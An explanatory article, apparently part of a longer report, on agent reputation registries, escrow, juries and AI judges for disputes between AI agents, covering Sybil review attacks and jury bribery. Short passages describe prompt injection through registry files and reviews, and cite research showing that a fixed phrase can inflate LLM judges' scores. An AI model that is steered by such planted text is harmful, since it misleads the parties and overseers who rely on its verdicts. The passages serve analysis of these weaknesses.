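An attacker could reduce this agent's average to exactly 0 with a single score of −360. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would bring its average to roughly 0. The contract accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so honest reviews can't realistically outweigh such an attack.

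A program can avoid the problem by counting only reviews with a particular label, but reviewers don't use labels consistently. On Ethereum, the scores labelled "review" had a median of 4, while a quarter were 86 or higher, which suggests that some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100. The program can also count only reviews from trusted reviewers, as the standard recommends. That would stop the attack, but a newcomer first needs to know whom to trust, and Xiong and colleagues found no established system for rating reviewers.

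### Testing the proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes, two of which mainly address clutter and confusion. A standard test of whether an agent is active would keep placeholders out of search results, though someone could cheat by running a trivial service. A list of approved labels, each with a unit and a permitted range, would prevent the score of −155,000 and the mix-up between 1 and 100. It wouldn't prevent false scores within the range, and someone would have to maintain the list. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a related proposal, includes a common risk score from 0 to 100.

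The third change is to replace the average with a median, or to drop the most extreme scores, and to limit how much each reviewer counts. This works well for agents with hundreds of real customers. But if an agent has four honest scores of 20, a cheater can raise the median to 100 by adding five fake scores of 100, which costs about 1.4 cents on Base. Limiting how much each reviewer counts does little to prevent this if the cheater can open another wallet.

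Requiring proof of a payment or a completed task seems more promising, but an agent's owner can pay himself and prove the payment. Suppose the owner of a bad forecast agent puts $10 in a second wallet and uses it to buy 1,000 of his own forecasts at a cent each. The $10 returns to him, so he loses only the fees. On Base, these are $2.70 for the reviews and about $2.60 for the payments if no facilitator covers them. He would then spend about $5.30 on 1,000 reviews with genuine proof of payment, compared with $2.70 if no proof were required.

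Giving larger payments more weight could make this worse. If he pays himself $1,000 once, the review would count as much as reviews of 100,000 one-cent purchases, and the payment would cost him only the ledger's fee. Weighting by payment size becomes effective if an outsider keeps part of each payment. With a 5% marketplace fee, the $1,000 payment would cost him $50, though honest sellers would pay the same fee.

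The contract would also have to check that the reviewer made the payment, because anyone can copy a payment reference from a public ledger. On Base, 770 reviews already cite a payment, and the study flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for reviews without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such claims mean little when nobody verifies them. But 669 of these reviews cite x402 payments that exist, and all but one went to the same marketplace's escrow contract. Either Sybils made or copied real payments, or the funding test mistook some of the marketplace's customers for Sybils. The study can't fully separate these explanations.

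Another suggestion is to make reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the review. This would make lying expensive, as long as somebody can judge whether a forecast was bad. It would also discourage honest reviews, since few people would lock up even a dollar to comment on a one-cent purchase.

Finally, the registry could treat wallets with a common funder as one reviewer. But then all of an exchange's customers would share one vote, and if the registry exempted exchanges to avoid this, cheats would fund their wallets from exchanges. Xiong and colleagues also mention verified identities, which would be harder to obtain in bulk, but the issuer could refuse to grant them.

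*AgentValve* (October 2026) limits a group's influence to the trust it has received from honest agents outside the group. For example, if outsiders trust a group of sellers with $50 in total, the group can't increase that amount by creating 10,000 more members who vouch for each other. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* also relies on agents endorsing or rejecting one another. These approaches resist Sybils better than counting reviews does, but an honest newcomer starts with no endorsements and may struggle to get the first one.

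### The proposers' position, and changes since May

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, which they don't describe. The proposers had acknowledged the main weakness, Sybil attacks, before launch. The standard says that these attacks remain possible, that its contribution is to make reviews public in a common format, and that others should build reputation systems on top. Ethernal calls the absence of an official score the standard's most consequential design choice.

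This is a fair defence against the charge that the registry fails at its stated purpose, but it is less convincing for the version that launched, because the earlier revision had stronger rules. That revision limited scores to between 0 and 100 and let customers review an agent only after the agent had authorised them. Those rules would have blocked the extreme scores and most sabotage by strangers, but an owner could still have authorised his own fake customers and refused reviews from real customers who were dissatisfied.

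The validation registry could provide better evidence than customers' opinions, since it is meant to record checks such as a repeated calculation or a hardware attestation. But Xiong and colleagues found no working copy on the three main ledgers by 13 May. In April Quicknode listed a third contract, apparently the validation registry, on several test networks. According to the official documentation, the registry's design is still under discussion with TEE specialists, and a revision is due later in 2026. When the project added the ledger 0G to its official list on 11 June, the entry contained only identity and reputation contracts, according to 0G Labs (2026).

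Developers have continued to build around the standard. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread has written an adapter that settles disputes over a calculation and records the outcome in both the validation and reputation registries. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's reputation across ledgers and keep penalties in place even if the agent cut its link to the ledger where it had misbehaved. Reputations currently differ widely between ledgers. Among 159 agents with reviews on both BSC and Base, the two sets of scores were essentially uncorrelated. Xiong and colleagues would prefer to fix the individual ledgers first, because combining reputations now would spread fake reviews from the weakest ledger.

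The registries also expose agents to prompt injection, since strangers can write the registration files and reviews that agents read. In a 14 May draft in the *ERC-8004* thread, Tiago Merlini Ferrão proposed that agents declare every source of ledger data they read. This would help the owner see where planted text could come from, but the model might still follow instructions in that text.

### Ratings run by companies

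Company-run ratings also suffer from fake reviews, and in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned buying and selling such reviews. But a company that handles payments knows who bought what. It can ask for a phone number or card before opening an account, and may notice that a hundred accounts use the same device. If it catches someone cheating, it can delete the reviews, close the accounts and withhold the earnings.

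ERC-8004 has no operator who can remove spam reviews or suspicious agents. According to Quicknode, only the wallet that posted a review can withdraw it, and even then the record stays on the ledger. Others can post a reply calling the review spam. A website can hide suspicious agents from its own listings, but the agents keep their identities and reviews everywhere else.

A marketplace owner can close an honest seller's account by mistake or favour its own products, and a seller who leaves usually loses her ratings. ERC-8004 lets her keep them when she switches to another marketplace. Competing companies can also calculate scores from the same public reviews. Helixa, for example, ignores the ledger's average and publishes its own score for agents on Base. But if most buyers come to rely on one company's score, that company will have much of a marketplace owner's power over who gets hired.

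The train agent may not need anyone's reviews for the one-cent forecast. It can buy a few forecasts, compare them with when the trains arrive, and keep its own record, which strangers can't add to. That doesn't work for a $40 ticket, because even the first mistake is expensive. For that purchase, a company that checks its sellers and can refund the money is currently a better guide than the public registry.

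## Settling disputes between agents: escrow, juries and arbitrators

Suppose a user's agent pays a stranger's agent $50 in USDC to translate a French rental contract into English. The translation arrives on time, but the user can't tell from it who has to pay for repairs. She says the translation is bad, and the seller disagrees.

A smart contract can confirm delivery and enforce a verdict, but a person or another system has to judge the quality of the work. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes escrow that pays sellers once they prove that they ran the agreed computation. That proof doesn't establish quality, because the right model can still produce a bad translation.

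### One judge, named in advance

The simplest arrangement is for both sides to accept a judge before the work starts. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed a standard escrow contract of this kind for Ethereum in February. It was still a draft in late November. The translation would go through these steps:

1. The buyer's agent creates a job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
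2. The two sides agree on the price, and the buyer's agent pays $50 into the contract.
3. The seller submits a reference to the finished work, such as its hash.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the seller, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the buyer.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

Once the money is in the contract, the buyer can't take it back on her own, which protects the seller while he works. But the draft lets the buyer name herself as evaluator, so she could read the translation, reject it and get her $50 back. The draft also warns that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and it provides no way to appeal.

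The last step also favours the buyer, because a seller who has delivered still loses his payment if the evaluator is slow or goes offline. The sample code in the draft favours the seller instead, because it pays the evaluator a percentage of the price only on approval. At 2%, an evaluator would earn $1 for approving the translation and nothing for rejecting it.

Developers testing an evaluation service reported in the standard's forum thread, *ERC-8183*, that they had replaced a percentage fee with a fixed fee per evaluation because of small jobs. They also planned to make evaluators put down a security deposit and to assign them at random, so that the buyer couldn't pick a friend. A post in the thread explains that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. If a seller offers a $25 bribe and the evaluator has a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the deposit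 has to be above $500. The deposit also requires a second judge to decide whether the evaluator was wrong.

Another participant in the *ERC-8183* thread objected that escrow is an ordinary service with nothing "agentic" about it. That is true, since the same contract would work for two people. A common format is still useful to an agent that hires hundreds of strangers, because it can use the same code with all of them.

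### Refunds for x402 payments

If the agent had paid over x402, only the seller could have returned the money. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) is a contract that holds a stablecoin payment for a fixed period, during which an arbiter can refund the buyer. The arbiter can't send the money to itself or to a third party. If the arbiter does nothing, the seller can withdraw the money when the period ends, so delay favours the seller here. Circle admits that a dishonest arbiter could buy goods under another address and approve its own refund.

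Base offers developers a similar service. According to Base's *Accept payments*, a seller can reserve a buyer's money in escrow and collect it after delivery, and the buyer can reclaim whatever the seller hasn't collected by the deadline. This protects the buyer better against a missing translation than a bad one, since a seller who has delivered anything can collect.

Small teams have built refund systems specifically for x402. ETHGlobal's *X402R&D* describes a hackathon prototype in which neutral agents would resolve disputes using rules and evidence. Product Hunt's *x402r Refund Protocol* describes its refund and arbitration add-on as a hackathon winner now in its second version. x402station's *x402-signals v0.2.0* (2026) gives sellers a standard way to publish their refund policies so that an agent can read them before paying, but it relies on sellers to honour them. Nobody seems to have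 published figures on how often buyers use any of these.

### Juries that reward agreement

Kleros, which has run on Ethereum since 2019, uses juries to settle disputes. *An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative (Full Version)* (2022) describes how Kleros would handle a disputed purchase. The buyer pays the jurors' fee, and both sides submit evidence. People volunteer for a specialised court by depositing Kleros's coins, and the system draws jurors at random from these volunteers. The jurors vote secretly, then reveal their votes.

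Jurors who vote with the majority share the fee and take coins from those who don't. A flat fee wouldn't work, as *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) explains, because anonymous jurors who don't care who wins could vote at random without opening the file. Suppose there are three jurors and each earns $5 for agreeing with the majority. Leaving deposits aside, one juror's rewards look like this:

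| The other two jurors | She votes "bad" | She votes "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote "bad" | $5 | $0 |
| Both vote "good" | $0 | $5 |

The table doesn't include the quality of the translation. The designers assume that jurors who can't consult one another will each expect the others to vote for the truth, because it is the most obvious answer to agree on, which game theorists call a Schelling point. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) objected that nobody had measured how often Kleros juries were wrong, so the assumption remained a conjecture. Jurors who can't read French might settle on a different obvious answer, such as siding with the person who complained, because people don't pay to complain about good work.

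The jury's accuracy also depends on its members. If three jurors are each right with probability *p*, independently, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When each juror is right 80% of the time, the jury is right 90% of the time. At 50%, the jury is also right 50% of the time, and at 40% it is right only 35% of the time, less often than a single juror. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), a jury design for the Solana ledger, would therefore let a court admit only people with a suitable credential, such as proof that they are qualified translators.

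### A bribe that costs nothing

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) described a way to corrupt such a vote, crediting the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose the translation is bad. The seller makes a binding promise, for example through a smart contract, to pay $5.10 to any juror who voted "good" if the majority votes "bad". If the majority votes "good", he owes nothing.

| The other two jurors | She votes "bad" | She votes "good" |
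|---|---|---|
| Both vote "bad" | $5 | $5.10 |
| Both vote "good" | $0 | $5 |

Voting "good" now pays more in both rows. If all three jurors care only about money, they vote "good", the seller wins, and he never has to pay the bribe. He needs only $5.10 to back his promise, because at most one of the three jurors can be in the minority.

Large deposits make this bribe harder. In Schuh's example, a juror in the minority loses 200 units of collateral. If the collateral were USDC, the seller would have to promise the juror more than $205 to cover the lost deposit and fee. He only needs to be able to pay that amount, though, and he still pays nothing if the attack succeeds.

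Buterin considered two other defences. A later vote could decide which jurors in the earlier one deserved a reward, so an attacker would have to corrupt every later vote as well. He found this fragile, because expecting even one future vote to be corrupt gives people a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the votes before it. Jurors could also agree to split, with just under half voting for the attacker's answer so that he has to pay them. But each juror would do better by joining that side, and once most of them do, the attacker wins without paying anyone.

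*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the simple scheme may have some resistance to bribery, because the other party can offer a rival bribe. It also mentions paying voters in a coin that should lose value if people find out that a vote was corrupt. UMA, a coin-holder voting system described below, relies on this. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, points out that a lower coin price makes the next attack cheaper.

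Appeals to larger juries also make corruption more expensive. Secret voting offers limited protection because, as Schuh concedes, a juror can prove to a briber how she voted. As a last resort, Kleros's coin holders can split the system in two and abandon the corrupted half. Buterin (2015) had already examined mechanisms in which people's own judgement decides which version survives in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, since any purely automatic mechanism fails against a large enough attacker.

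Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining is also vulnerable to bribery in theory but has survived. Perhaps enough participants are honest to make attackers unsure of success. An attacker would also gain little from bribing jurors in a dispute over a $50 translation, so bribery is a greater threat to votes that decide who gets millions.

### When a dispute is too small

The fee is a bigger problem for the $50 translation. In Schuh's example, three jurors are paid 5 USDC each to decide a 2,000 USDC dispute in about four days. The same jury would cost $15 for the translation, or 30% of its price. An appeal would go to seven jurors and cost another $35, bringing the total to $50 before the extra deposit the appellant must put down.

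Suppose an honest buyer has an 80% chance of winning. If she pays the $15 fee whatever the verdict, a complaint about a job worth *V* is worthwhile only if 0.8 × *V* exceeds $15, so *V* must be more than $18.75. On smaller jobs, a seller can deliver bad work without fear of the jury. The loser could pay instead, which requires both sides to deposit the fee beforehand. The buyer then risks the $15 only in the 20% of cases she loses, and the smallest worthwhile claim falls to $3.75.

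The second rule also makes dishonest complaints cheaper. A buyer who received a good translation might file anyway, hoping the jury gets it wrong.

| Who pays the $15 | Smallest honest claim worth filing | How often the jury must be right to make a false $50 claim unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, win or lose | $18.75 | 70% |
| The loser | $3.75 | 77% |

These sums hold only if $5 is enough to pay a juror to compare two versions of a rental contract. If careful work cost $15 per juror, the jury would cost $45 and a claim would have to exceed $56 under the first rule, so the $50 translation would be too small. A one-cent train forecast is too small under every rule.

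Most jobs don't end in a dispute. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people challenge about 1.5% of the answers proposed on UMA. At that rate, a marketplace could add about 23 cents to the price of each job and pay for a $15 jury for every complaint. The rate would probably be higher if complaining were free.

### Kleros's caseload, and two rulings on Polymarket

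*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) calls Kleros the most active dispute service on Ethereum. Aragon Court, a similar service, had settled fewer than 50 disputes by then. Kleros's cases include escrow disputes, insurance claims and disagreements about which entries belong on curated lists.

In January 2022, *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* reported that Kleros had "allegedly" settled more than a thousand disputes. Schuh still gives "more than 1,000" in October 2026. Either Kleros has had few new cases or people keep repeating an old number. A thousand cases in seven years would be about three a week, enough to show that the procedure works but not that it could serve millions of agents.

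UMA has decided disputes over far more money. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, uses it to settle contested results. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, which was $750 in one 2025 market. The answer stands if nobody objects within a set period, which can be as short as two hours. Otherwise, holders of UMA's coin vote over two to four days, and their votes are weighted by how many coins they hold.

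In one Polymarket market, about $7 million depended on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market's estimated probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement, and that UMA's voters then confirmed "yes". ForkLog repeated an allegation that one holder had used three accounts to vote with 5 million coins, a quarter of all votes. Polymarket admitted that the result was not what its users had expected but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

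A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so others must also have voted "yes". They may have believed it, or expected it to win and wanted to be on the winning side. *SoK* found that UMA's five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling by themselves. A randomly drawn jury gives a large holder less power. Someone with a quarter of the deposits, split among many identities, would have a majority on a three-person jury about 16% of the time and on a seven-person jury about 7% of the time.

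The other ruling was on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading at over $200 million. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others disagreed because the pieces didn't match and he wore no tie. UMA's voters decided "no". Angry traders blamed concentrated voting power, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

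The translation dispute is more like the one over the suit than the one over the minerals deal. Voters can look up whether a government has signed something, but they need a definition to judge what counts as a "suit" or a "bad translation", and the parties should agree on one before any money changes hands. The buyer could specify, for example, that the translation must include every clause and get the names and sums right.

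In August 2025 UMA's voters approved a reform that lets only listed addresses, initially 37, propose results for Polymarket. This should reduce careless proposals. But anyone can still challenge a proposal, and the same large holders decide the vote, so the reform would not have prevented a wrong vote on the minerals deal.

### AI judges

A language model could judge the translation for much less. At $5 per million input tokens, reading a contract and its translation costs 5 cents if they total 10,000 tokens. GenLayer, a ledger built for this purpose, has several computers run language models, not necessarily the same one. One computer proposes a verdict, the others vote on whether to accept it, and a party who disagrees can appeal to a larger group. As with human jurors, using several models helps only if they make different mistakes.

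Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes that UMA had already settled. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

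The consistency of the best models is encouraging, but a model that kept making the same mistake would rule against the same party every time. The agreement figures are harder to interpret because a model scored a point for matching UMA even where UMA was wrong. The researchers also relied on the prompt to keep the models from using information published after the ruling, so some may have found the answer online. Newer models might do better, but the test would have the same faults.

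Manipulation is a more serious weakness, since the seller could hide a prompt injection in the translation. In 2024, researchers at Cambridge found that adding a short, fixed phrase to a text could make models give it a high score regardless of its quality. Models were harder to fool when they compared two texts than when they graded one, so a judge might do better if it compared the disputed translation with one from another source.

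*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes using models as a middle layer, with people deciding the ambiguous cases. In the translation dispute, a model's ruling might cost 5 cents, and either side could pay $15 for human jurors if it disagreed with the ruling. Most small disputes would end with the model's ruling.

### Card disputes and ordinary arbitration

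If the buyer had paid by card, she could have complained to her bank. American law lets cardholders bring complaints about quality to the card issuer, but generally only if the purchase cost more than $50 and was made in their own state or within 100 miles of their home. The translation's price was one cent too low to qualify. The card networks' own rules are more generous and cover many purchases that were not as described.

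The bank doesn't usually charge her for this, but the seller's payment company often charges him about $15, as much as the three jurors would cost. Banks are better at checking whether a parcel arrived than at assessing a translation from French. Their main advantage is that a chargeback can take back money the seller has already received, whereas a smart contract can refund only what it still holds.

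Professional arbitration services can appoint an arbitrator who reads French, knows rental law and gives reasons for the decision. Their fees usually run to hundreds of dollars, so arbitration makes sense for a translation company's annual contract but not for one $50 job.

### Who is liable, and whether courts accept the verdict

An AI agent can't own property in its own name or be sued, so the buyer's claim is against a person or company. Gong notes that the agent may depend on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator or other agents, each of which may be run by someone else. The buyer's simplest claim is probably against whoever offered the translation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That customer knew whom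 to sue, but the buyer may not if the translator is known only by an anonymous wallet.

Under a 2026 draft hosted by the IETF, an internet standards body, an agent can only flag a problem, and the person or company behind it must file the dispute and pay the fee. An arbitrator then signs a ruling that releases, refunds or splits the escrow. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and this one isn't a standard.

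If the $50 is in escrow, nobody needs a court to carry out the verdict. Courts matter when the loser wants the money back or the winner is owed more than the escrow holds. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, but a court can refuse if a party never agreed to arbitrate or had no fair chance to present its case. A court might refuse on those grounds to enforce a verdict from anonymous jurors who lose money if they dissent.

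In 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award based on a Kleros verdict in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. The parties had appointed an ordinary arbitrator, who put the question to Kleros and wrote the jurors' answer into his own award. Because the court was enforcing a conventional award, the case doesn't show that courts would accept a verdict straight from the ledger. Rules published in Britain the same year also rely on an arbitrator, who can carry out a decision by moving the disputed coins directly. Consumers have extra protection. In England, for example, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less, so the translation's buyer could ignore it and go to court.

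Supporters of ledger-based courts can reply that few people would sue over $50, especially if the buyer lives in Lyon and the seller in Nairobi, so without a jury, even an imperfect one, the seller would always keep the money. This is a strong argument if the jury is reasonably accurate. If the jury were right only half the time, a dishonest buyer who paid the $15 fee and complained about a perfect translation would gain $10 on average, and honest sellers would be better off with no jury. Complaints like this become unprofitable when the jury is right 70% of the time. For three independent jurors to reach that level, each has to be right about 64% of the time, which is hard only for jurors who don't read French.
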